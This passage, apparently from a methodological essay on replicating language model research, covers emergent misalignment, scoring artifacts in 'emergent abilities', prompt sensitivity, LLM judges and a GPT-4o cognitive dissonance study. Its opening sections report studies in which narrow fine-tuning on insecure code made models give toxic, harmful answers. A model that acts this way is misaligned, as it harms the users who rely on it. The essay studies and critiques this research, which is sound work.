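Other effects have been observed well beyond the laboratory that first reported them. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described what they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned several models, continuing the training of existing checkpoints on a smaller set of examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

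In one control, training on secure code did not produce the effect, so neither fine-tuning nor training on code is enough by itself to cause it. In a second control, the training examples presented the insecure code as educational material, and the effect did not appear there either. Training on insecure code is therefore not enough either, and the context in which the assistant supplies the code seems to matter.

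In this experiment the treatment is the training, and the prompts only measure its result, whereas in the prompting studies the prompt was the treatment. This affects what counts as a repetition. Suppose a team trains one model on insecure code and asks it 10,000 questions. The team will know that checkpoint's rate of harmful answers very precisely, but not how much the rate would vary if they repeated the training with the examples in a different order. If five training runs give rates with a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of their average is 6/√5, or 2.7 points, and asking more questions will hardly reduce it.

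The team also needs to know how the model behaved before fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticises the use of ordinary safety tests for this, because they measure how safe a model is at one moment, not what fine-tuning changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checkpoint gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of general questions. The figure rises to 12 per cent if the checkpoint is trained on insecure code, but only to 3 per cent if it is instead trained on the same amount of secure code. The insecure code accounts for 9 of the 12 points, because 1 point was there before and 2 came with any training on code. The questions must also cover subjects other than that of the training, and the scoring has to separate harmful answers from incompetent ones, since fine-tuning can also damage a model's abilities.

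Researchers have found the effect in models of different families and sizes. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, it also appears with different methods of fine-tuning, including one that trains only a very small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect therefore has a much better record than EmotionPrompting. But according to the same paper, the methods of measurement have barely changed as the list of cases has grown. Most studies ask a small set of open-ended questions and turn the answers into a single rate. CERN and NAL had different detectors, whereas these laboratories vary the treatment but measure its effect in much the same way, so a fault in the shared questions could affect all their results.

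Later studies have also found limits. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open-source models, both large. The effect tended to be more severe in larger models (r = 0.67). The paper suggests that models below some threshold of capacity may not show the effect reliably.

That correlation is imprecise. If it rests on the 12 open-source models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.90. The consistent cases are also all DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters, so something other than size about those two families could be responsible. Large size may make the effect more likely, but it can't be a simple requirement, because one of the two models in which Betley and colleagues saw the strongest effect has only 32 billion parameters.

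The title *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* refers to another finding, that models learned the task they were being trained on before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90 per cent of the task performance. For closed models, where outsiders can't inspect the intermediate checkpoints, a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the weights at each step) removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

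I think emergent misalignment is still a real effect, not an artifact of too much training, because an effect can depend on conditions, just as lead melts only when it is hot enough. The finding changes the claim from "training on insecure code makes models harmful" to "long enough training on insecure code makes some models harmful". That changes the practical lesson a good deal, since a developer can monitor the training and stop it early.

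*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) appears to disagree about how avoidable the effect is. It tried different training schedules and found no strong examples of models that behaved better in general while fitting the training data equally well. But a model whose training stops early usually fits the data less closely, and one that keeps 90 per cent of the task performance has still lost some of it. Both results can be true if most of the harm arises in the last part of the fit.

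The same study found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions drawing far worse answers than others. The numbers that models computed internally while processing a test question, before any training on the narrow task, partly predicted how aligned their answers to that question would be after the training, so the differences between questions were not pure noise. By contrast, nobody has found a way to predict which questions will gain from politeness. Researchers still dispute why such narrow training has such broad effects, but they can agree on much of what an explanation has to account for.

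### Can one checkpoint have a phenomenon of its own?

An effect that occurs in only one model can still be real. Lead melts at 327 degrees, and the fact that tin melts at 232 doesn't make that figure an artifact. Likewise, if emergent misalignment had turned up only in GPT-4o, its absence from other models would not have shown that it was an artifact.

Bogen and Woodward count the rate at which the sun emits neutrinos as a phenomenon, even though it belongs to a single object. The experiment with the underground vat of cleaning fluid measured this rate, and theories of nuclear reactions in the sun must, in their view, explain it. They deliberately leave open what kind of thing a phenomenon has to be. Their warning about artifacts concerns effects that change with the detection procedure, not effects that change with the object under study.

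A regularity found in only one checkpoint can therefore be a phenomenon. It should appear with many wordings and different scoring rules, and when the experimenters did not expect it. By this standard, a tendency that 20 teams can find in one model by 20 methods is more likely to count as a phenomenon than one that appears in 20 models but only with a single peculiar prompt.

Unlike the melting point of lead, though, a tendency found in one checkpoint may not have an explanation that also covers other cases, which matters more to theorists than to users. A theory of metals explains the melting points of lead and tin with the same principles. A checkpoint's tendency becomes interesting to a theorist when it can be placed in a similar series. For example, if the rate of switching rises with the amount of training on human ratings, one model's 55 per cent is one value in that series. If the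 55 per cent instead comes from a few odd documents in that model's training data, it is a fact only about that model, though people who rely on the model will still want to know it.

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2023) considers a broader version of the sceptic's complaint in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, which describes two objections to studying language models at all. The first is that models change so quickly that findings about one will be obsolete when the next appears. The second is that models are tools and not natural kinds, so experimenting on them is like experimenting on toaster ovens.

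Trott's reply to the second objection is that somebody understands how a toaster oven works, because people designed it on known principles, whereas nobody designed most of a language model's behaviour that way. That seems right, and it would apply to one checkpoint as much as to all of them. His main reply to the first objection is that models are already widely used, so people might as well understand them. This is a good reason to study a current model, but it doesn't show that the results will last. That has to be tested for each effect. The benefit of "let's think step by step" seems to have faded within two years, while emergent misalignment has so far persisted across several generations of models.

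### Ten models that read the same books

Testing ten models provides less than ten times as much evidence for a claim about language models in general as testing one, because the models are not independent. Their training text overlaps, some developers also train their models partly on the output of other models, and many published models are fine-tuned versions of the same few open ones.

Statistics offers a way to see how much this costs. Let K be the number of models, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, meaning how strongly their departures from the average over all possible models go together. The K models then carry as much information about that average as

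K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. With a hundred models it is still just under 2. If the rates of individual models have a standard deviation of 15 points, ten independent models would give an average with a standard error of 4.7 points, while ten models correlated at 0.5 would give 11.1. Nobody knows the true value of ρ for most behaviours, and a survey of existing models can't reveal what they all have in common. The calculation does show that adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping.

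It would be better to add models that differ in a possible cause of the effect, such as training on human ratings. Disagreement between models also helps narrow down the cause. When 10 of 12 models trained on broadly similar text fail to show consistent emergent misalignment, the text they share can't be enough to cause it.

Tests of later models can also depend on earlier reports, because descriptions of a famous effect enter the text those models are trained on. A model released in 2026 may have been trained on papers about emergent misalignment and on the questions researchers use to detect it. If it behaves as those papers describe, the effect may have recurred, or the model may be imitating the papers. New questions would help distinguish these possibilities, as would testing models whose training data ended before the first report.

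### When the model changes or disappears

All of these repetitions require the second team to have access to the model. A team measuring the melting point of lead can use lead from any supplier, but only the developer can provide a closed model, which outsiders can use without having its weights.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies can prevent replication by changing or withdrawing their models. Updates are sometimes unannounced and can have large effects. Performance on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can run the test on them again.

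A closed product also contains more than a language model. It may have a hidden system prompt, filters that alter or block replies, a search engine, or a memory of the user's earlier conversations. Outsiders can't tell which part is responsible for a given behavior, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. If the switching rate drops from one month to the next, the developer may have retrained the model or just added a sentence to the system prompt.

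They conclude that a closed model is good enough for an existence proof, which needs only one authentic output, and for producing solutions that people can verify independently, such as mathematical proofs. A closed model would be adequate for measuring how a model behaves only if its developer guaranteed access to fixed versions, and to their knowledge no developer does so with the necessary assurances. Findings about a closed model therefore apply reliably only to the particular runs that produced them.

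This last conclusion is a little too strict. Some companies let customers choose a dated version, and Angermeir and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that it makes no changes to such a version that affect its outputs. They add that nobody has shown how well this promise holds. A researcher can get some evidence herself by running the same control prompts in every session. Suppose a control prompt produced "yes" in 500 of 1,000 runs in March and in 620 of 1,000 in September. That difference of 12 percentage points is more than five times its standard error, so something has changed, and she shouldn't combine her results from the two months. Stable results on the control prompts are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an update may affect objections to correct answers without affecting her controls.

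Withdrawing a model is worse for replication than changing it. Michaelov and colleagues write that research on a retired model "expires" with it. A claim such as "The June version usually switched after this sentence" is still true or false, but no one can test it with a new wording, a better control or a different scoring rule. Later critics have only the original researcher's records, and if she kept only her averages, they can't check how she scored the replies.

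Open models solve much of this, since anyone can store a copy of the weights and run the same checkpoint years later. Michaelov and colleagues still advise researchers to record the software and hardware, which can change the output of identical weights. But the models people can study most thoroughly are often not the ones they most want to know about. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from smaller open models will not always carry over to the largest commercial systems, and the dependence of emergent misalignment on size is a concrete reason to take this seriously. A team could establish an effect beyond doubt in a model that it can keep, test it once in a closed model that millions of people use, and find six months later that no one can check the second result.

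## When results change with the prompt or the scoring, is that noise?

Results from an unaltered checkpoint change when a researcher rewords the prompt or scores the replies differently. This variation can be noise, the combined effect of many small local factors, which the researcher can average out. It can also come from the scoring rule, in which case the numbers differ although the model does much the same thing each time. Or an identifiable feature of the prompt can push the results in a consistent direction, and that regularity is itself a phenomenon for a theory to explain.

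Suppose a model abandons correct answers after 70 per cent of the short objections a researcher has written and after 40 per cent of the long ones. Her scoring program may be counting every "sorry" as a switch, and short objections may draw more apologies. The easiest check is to have people rescore the replies she already has. If they find no gap, the program produced it. If they find the same gap, she writes new short and long objections and predicts, before running them, that the short ones will cause more switching. Rerunning the old objections would not help, because the short ones she wrote may happen to be more persuasive. The gap is a regularity if it recurs with the new objections. If it disappears, it was probably noise from her original choice of wordings.

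A gap can also have several sources. If rescoring shrinks it from 30 points to 10, the scoring rule accounts for 20 points, and the researcher can then test explanations for the other 10.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Rescoring was central to a dispute about what happens as language models get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero as models grew, measured by their number of parameters (weights), and then rose steeply. These jumps worried people concerned with AI safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

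In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and is scored by exact match, which counts it as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

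| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

As the model's per-token accuracy improves steadily from 80 to 95 per cent, its exact-match score jumps from 11 to 60 per cent, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues combined this with an assumption about size. The loss per token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct token, and in many experiments it falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters and an answer of L tokens, they write

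loss = (N/c)^α, with α < 0

p = e^(−loss)

exact match ≈ p^L

where c and α are constants. Nothing in these formulas changes abruptly, yet exact match for long answers stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs fast. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true exact-match rate of 0.1 per cent will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times in ten, so it looks completely incapable.

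Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, which can greatly affect the exact-match score. With 80 per cent of tokens correct, exact match could be zero, if every answer contained exactly two wrong tokens, or 80 per cent, if all the wrong tokens fell in one fifth of the answers. The formula therefore shows that smooth progress can look sudden, but we need real outputs to tell whether it did.

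In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer and colleagues tested four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match.

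Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two of its 39 preferred scoring rules accounted for over 92 per cent of the jumps that Wei had identified by hand. One was exact match, and the other gives a model 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 49 to 51 per cent moves that score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and that probability, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. When they switched to the Brier score for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared.

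The 92 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how often BIG-Bench used those two scoring rules. If 90 per cent of all its results used them, we would expect about 90 per cent of the jumps to appear under them, whatever the cause. The rescored outputs are better evidence, since only the scoring changed.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced sudden jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, a sudden "ability" appeared. This showed that the procedure could produce the effect without its supposed cause, just as observers in Vienna still reported protons when the source was shielded.

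### Which jumps survive?

The 2023 paper says it does not rule out emergent abilities, and later work has found both smooth and abrupt changes. Some of that work supports predictability. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), the DataDecide project used continuous scores to make results on five well-known benchmarks over 80 per cent predictable, with 0.01 per cent of the computation the full-sized models required.

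Du and colleagues disagree with the claim that continuous scores remove the jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that an ability appears when a model's training loss reaches a certain threshold, and that this threshold remains even with continuous scores. They propose to call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition doesn't require a sudden jump, since performance could stay at the level of guessing until the loss reached the threshold and then improve steadily. A developer who knew the threshold could also anticipate when the ability would appear, because loss is fairly predictable.

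*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites four studies that found sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples, or in a model's internal representations during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's text, including vocabulary and word length, changed abruptly at the same point in training. These measures have no cutoff, so a badly chosen one could not explain the change.

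Much of this evidence concerns sudden changes during training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Even if every model in a family suddenly learned to add at some point in its training, a chart of the finished models' scores by size could still show a gentle slope.

Averages can also hide jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes results that are bimodal across random seeds (the numbers that fix a model's starting weights and other chance features of its training). Suppose that, of ten models trained at one size, two reach 95 per cent accuracy and eight reach 5 per cent. The average is 23 per cent, though no model scores near that. If six of ten succeed at a larger size, the average rises to 59 per cent. This looks like gradual improvement, even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. Researchers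 who rescore with a smoother measure therefore also need to look at individual runs and questions.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test for this dispute. Researchers score models of many sizes with both exact match and a continuous measure, fit a curve to the continuous scores from before the jump, and use it to predict the model size at which exact match should rise sharply. If the prediction is right, the threshold produced the jump. If the continuous score also jumps, the metric is not the cause. This test is more demanding than finding a measure that gives a smooth curve, because the prediction can fail.

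A jump that comes from exact-match scoring can still matter to users. Someone who needs a ten-digit account number gets no benefit from nine correct digits, so a rise from 11 to 60 per cent is a large practical change for them. But the table above already explains the rise, so it would be a mistake to look for a reorganisation inside the model to account for it.

### Twelve templates, scored two ways

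Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument about sensitivity to prompts in *Flaw or Artifact?*, which examined how much of it comes from rigid scoring. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three closed models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each model answered questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates, which differed in the wording of the instructions and in details such as whether letters or numbers labelled the options. The models always chose the most probable next token, so sampling added no variation.

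For three multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual method compares the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options. In the alternative, the model writes a reply and another language model, the judge, decides whether it matches the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual method ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its average accuracy was about 90 per cent and the standard deviation fell to half a point.

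The ranking of models also became more stable with the judge. Hua and colleagues measured this by a rank correlation, which is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the four open models, it rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on the harder GPQA Diamond. The paper also gives higher figures for the judge, such as 0.90 on GPQA Diamond, but these include the closed models, for which it has no results by the usual method. Comparing the same four models is fairer, and their ranking on GPQA Diamond still changed a good deal from template to template.

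On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a scoring program that treated equivalent expressions as equal did as well as a language model judge, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for both. So the problem was poor matching of answers, which researchers can fix without a language model judge.

The multiple-choice comparison changes more than the scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs, but here one method uses probabilities and the other uses a written reply. The two methods don't always show a model choosing the same option, so part of the improvement may come from measuring a different behaviour. Hua and colleagues have good evidence that the detection procedure produced most of Gemma 2's variation on ARC-Challenge, but less evidence about which part of the procedure caused it.

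People also checked a sample of the replies, 50 questions per benchmark with all 12 templates, and mostly agreed with the judge. Hua and colleagues emphasise how consistent the answers were, but correctness was the same with all 12 templates for only 73 per cent of the questions, and for only 52 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The answers to the other questions were right with some templates and wrong with others.

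These changes are compatible with very stable averages. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, 14 per cent of the sampled questions changed. Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which 140 answers are right or wrong at random with each new template, while the other 860 never change. The standard deviation of the total score is

√(140 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.9 questions

or about 0.6 percentage points, close to the half point that the researchers measured. A company that compares models by their average scores could reasonably ignore such variation. A student who asks one of those 140 questions would get an answer that depends on the phrasing.

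### When the judge is sensitive too

Using a model as judge adds another prompt, the judge's instructions, to the detection procedure. Hua and colleagues reran the ARC-Challenge analysis with GPT-4o mini as judge instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash and got nearly the same results. The exception was Gemini's own answers, whose accuracy varied four times as much across templates when Gemini judged them as when GPT-4o mini did.

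Newer results are less reassuring about judges. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions while trying to preserve their meaning, across many tasks and several judge families. This changed verdicts and, in some settings, reversed the ranking of the models being evaluated. The judges' verdicts also varied more than those of the study's human annotators. Combining verdicts from several wordings made the results considerably more robust.

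This result does not refute *Flaw or Artifact?*, which reworded the questions to the tested models but not the instructions to the judge. Its judge also had a simpler task than many, since it only compared a reply with a known correct answer. The wording of the instructions can matter more when a judge decides which of two essays is better. The new result does limit the paper's advice to use judges more widely, because the judge's prompt may become a new source of variation. Someone who replaces a rigid program with a judge should therefore test several versions of that prompt.

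She should also find out how often the judge changes its verdict when the prompt stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that this can happen, so a different verdict after rewording may come from the new wording or from the judge's own inconsistency. Suppose a judge changes its verdict in 10 per cent of pairs with reworded instructions and in 6 per cent of pairs with identical ones. Only the extra 4 percentage points are evidence that the wording matters.

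### A direction predicted in advance

Some variation remains even with better scoring and follows a pattern that researchers predicted before they looked. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that training a language model to predict the next word of internet text should affect how it performs other tasks, such as decoding a cipher. They expected a model to do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even though probability is irrelevant to decoding a cipher.

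Their argument uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher only one output fits the input, so a model that had learned the cipher perfectly could decode it using P(input | output) alone. If the model has learned it imperfectly, several outputs seem possible, and the choice also depends on P(output), their general probability as text. Suppose the correct decoding is "Well, if they don't code, so be it." The model's estimate of P(input | output) favours "code" over "come" by 20 to 1, but "come" is 100 times as probable in that sentence, so the combined odds favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it did this calculation, not that models actually carry it out.

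They tested this with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news site and made less probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of those versions to make the least probable set. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. The difference of 38 points is about six times its standard error.

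Shuffled sentences are ungrammatical as well as less probable than ordinary ones. A second experiment avoids this problem by changing only one word in each ordinary sentence and keeping the grammar intact. The predicted mistake is that the model will put the expected word back. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did so more often than they decoded the sentence correctly. In one coded message, people were building "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl".

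By the same reasoning, models should do better on tasks that are common in their training text than on rare tasks that are equally simple. McCoy and colleagues estimated how common the tasks are by counting examples or mentions in a large collection of web pages.

| Comparison | Difference in frequency | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 or rot-2 | Rot-13 is about 60 times as common | About 50% or 2% |
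| Sorting words in alphabetical or reverse order | Alphabetical is about 150 times as common | 80% or 32% |
| Sorting numbers in descending or ascending order | Descending is about 1.5 times as common | 80% or 82% |

The numbers serve as a control, because their two directions had similar frequencies. Accuracy was also similar in both directions, whereas one should have been harder if models simply did worse on reversed orders. The amount of counting can't explain the cipher results either, since GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but 2 per cent with a shift of 2.

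The effects of politeness were scatter, in that nobody could predict which questions it would help. McCoy and colleagues predicted which condition would be harder, which wrong answers to expect, and where there would be little difference. They compared common and rare versions of seven tasks, and the common version was easier every time. If the direction were random and the tasks independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 128. That figure is only a rough guide because they chose the tasks themselves, but they had committed to the predicted directions beforehand.

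The explanation is systematic in Bogen and Woodward's sense, because a few assumptions about training account for results on many different tasks. But it gives only the direction of each difference, not its size, so nobody could have derived 51 and 13 per cent from it. It also does not explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common on the web. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from the pages they counted. That is plausible, but if researchers could adjust the frequencies after every surprise, the theory would fit any result. The theory is testable only if they measure probability independently of the model's accuracy.

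### Does the pattern persist in reasoning models?

In 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through problems in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same tasks. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable.

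The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. This could mean that how common a task was no longer affected o1's performance, or that the tasks had become too easy to show the effect, since two scores near 100 per cent can't differ by much. To find out, the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", and o1 again did substantially better with alphabetical than with reverse order.

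They also counted the tokens that o1 used before answering, as a second measure of difficulty. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent, but used far more tokens for the second letters. Judged by accuracy alone, the two tasks would have seemed equally easy. For three of the five kinds of task, however, the common and rare versions took almost the same number of tokens, so the token counts only partly support the claim that task frequency affects difficulty.

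The o1 result is better evidence that the pattern persists than that the theory behind it is right. Before reporting their results, McCoy and colleagues wrote that training in reasoning might remove the effect, while training in next-word prediction might preserve it, so they could also have explained a model with no effect. A sharper test would be to predict that the gap shrinks as training in reasoning increases, then compare checkpoints of one model that differ only in how much of this training they have had.

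The model they tested is now two years old, and newer ones may decode these ciphers almost perfectly. Researchers would then need harder messages or token counts to detect any effect. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) avoids the problem of easy questions by giving Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 strings of random letters and asking which shift produced them. Random strings contain no message, so all 26 answers (including a shift of zero) are equally plausible, and any consistent preference must come from the model or the rest of the prompt. If McCoy and colleagues are right, models should favour shifts of 1, 3 and 13.

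### Sensitivity as a research tool

Holtzman and Tan argue more generally that sensitivity to prompts makes the science of prompting more powerful, because every change that alters a model's behaviour is a clue to what the behaviour depends on. They accept that it is a nuisance for people who want dependable results. They think that a model given little context has to use small signs to infer a great deal, including who probably wrote the text and why. Even a comma that seems meaningless to people may be such a sign, since well-placed commas in the training text may go with correct answers to mathematical problems.

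If that is right, a researcher who only averages over wordings discards useful information. She could test the idea about commas by moving one comma in each of many prompts and checking whether misplaced commas lower accuracy on new problems.

Most sensitivities don't come with such an idea, and they are easy to collect. A program could make 500 small edits to a prompt and list the 60 that changed the score. About 25 of the 500 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, and others might disappear under better scoring. Even if the rest are all genuine, the list applies only to that prompt. Holtzman and Tan themselves require prompt science to find regularities and make claims that could turn out to be false, and a list of past results does neither.

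Their general account of sensitivity doesn't supply the missing regularity. If models infer a lot from small signs, we should expect small changes to matter, but we can't tell from this whether a particular edit will raise or lower the score. *Embers of Autoregression* has the same limitation where it lists sensitivity to wording as an effect of next-word training. Its predictions about ciphers are much stronger because they specify the direction of the effect.

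A researcher can check whether her list contains a regularity by using half of it to predict the rest. Suppose the list has 200 edits whose effects have recurred in new runs, and about half of them raise accuracy while the others lower it. She studies 100 of them and forms a rule, for example that edits which make a prompt look more like a textbook raise accuracy. Someone who hasn't seen the scores then uses the rule to predict whether each of the other 100 raises or lowers accuracy. Guessing would get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5. If the rule gets 52 right, it has done little better than guessing, and she hasn't yet found a regularity. If it gets 75 right, she has found something that a theory might explain, and she can try the rule on a different prompt.

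## When a result repeats, which phenomenon does it show?

Researchers can agree that a result repeats and still disagree about what it shows. Bogen and Woodward take an example from two studies of the frontal lobes, the front part of the brain. Brenda Milner tested patients who had lost part of their frontal lobes in surgery, and Hans-Lukas Teuber tested patients with gunshot wounds. Both researchers compared their patients with healthy people on tasks such as card sorting and visual search. Besides the test scores, Milner had surgeons' drawings of the damaged areas, and Teuber had X-rays of the skull.

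Milner concluded that frontal damage makes people worse at giving up a failed strategy and finding a new one, while Teuber concluded that it disrupts a kind of coordination between the senses and movement.

Suppose a patient with brain damage keeps sorting cards by colour after the tester has told him that colour is wrong. He may be stuck on his strategy, as Milner thought, or he may have trouble making his hand follow what he sees, as Teuber thought. Either problem would produce the same low score, however often the tester repeated the task. The score depends on the damage, as Woodward's definition of reliability requires, but not on which of the two problems the damage caused. A different task could separate them, such as one in which the patient has to change strategy but answers only by speaking. He should still do badly if Milner is right, but improve if Teuber is right.

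### Effects as evidence

In *Phenomena and Objects of Research in the Cognitive and Behavioral Sciences*, Feest (2017) argues that psychologists spend much of their time on questions like this one. They study what she calls objects of research, such as memory, attention and emotion. These objects are "epistemically blurry", meaning that researchers don't yet know where their boundaries lie or which regularities belong to them. In her view, most experiments help to describe such an object, and explanation comes later.

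Her main example is working memory, which holds information for a short time. In 1956 George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. But people group items into chunks. Someone who recognises BBC, NASA and CERN in a string of eleven letters has only three things to remember, so a count of letters would exaggerate the capacity. Nelson Cowan tried to correct for this in 2000 and arrived at about four. Critics asked how he could be sure he had prevented chunking, and whether he had defined a chunk properly.

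Chunking is a stable effect, and the researchers in this debate were using it to decide how to measure working memory, not trying to explain chunking itself. They already had to assume that chunking in the laboratory reflects a process in working memory, and that assumption could be wrong.

Feest still calls the chunking effect a phenomenon, because it recurs under specified conditions. She denies only that such effects are typically what psychologists want to explain. She also thinks Bogen and Woodward use "phenomenon" in two senses, for a repeatable regularity and for a stable feature of the world with its own repeatable characteristics.

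A stable effect can be treated as the phenomenon to explain, as long as its name doesn't include an interpretation. This works for the melting of lead, and it is good enough for a company that only needs to predict what a model will do with a fixed prompt. But suppose a model repeatedly rates a politician higher after writing in his favour. That difference between conditions is an experimental effect. Calling it "cognitive dissonance" adds a claim about what the effect shows, and that claim can be false even if the effect appears every time.

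### The essays about Putin

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort that, according to a well-known psychological theory, people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Psychologists often study it by asking people to write an essay against their own opinion. The writers' opinions then tend to move towards the position they argued for. The shift is larger when they believe they chose to write the essay, and in some experiments it occurs only then. The usual explanation is that people who chose freely have to make sense of what they did, because they can't blame it on orders.

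Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their first study they held 150 conversations on the ChatGPT website. The model wrote an essay of about 600 words in favour of Vladimir Putin in 50 of them, an essay against him in another 50, and a control essay about the normal distribution in the remaining 50. The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked the model to rate Putin's leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision on seven-point scales. They told it not to base its answers on the earlier task. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one answer couldn't affect the next.

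The researchers also controlled for a local factor that many studies overlook. In pilot studies, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin had varied by day and by account. If all the negative essays had come from an account that happened to be giving low ratings, the result would have looked like attitude change. So they collected the conversations in sets of one from each condition, each set from a single account on a single day.

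In standard deviations of all the ratings, the average rating was 1.04 after a positive essay, about zero after the control essay and −1.03 after a negative one.

Lehr and colleagues point out that these effects are larger than those in human experiments, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model's ratings moved further. They use Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation within the groups. If a rating rises by one point, d is 2 when the standard deviation is half a point and about 0.7 when it is a point and a half. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt will usually vary less than different people do, so the same change in ratings can produce a much larger d for a model.

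The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions, and added a comparison between choice and no choice. In the choice conditions, the researchers told the model, "You can freely choose which type of essay to write." They also said they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. In the no-choice conditions, they told the model it must write for one side and ended with a sentence such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

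| Essay | Average rating, no choice | Average rating, choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Relative to the controls, choice increased the shift by 0.29 after positive essays and 0.27 after negative ones. Calculated from the published standard deviations, these increases are about 3.9 and 2.8 times their standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

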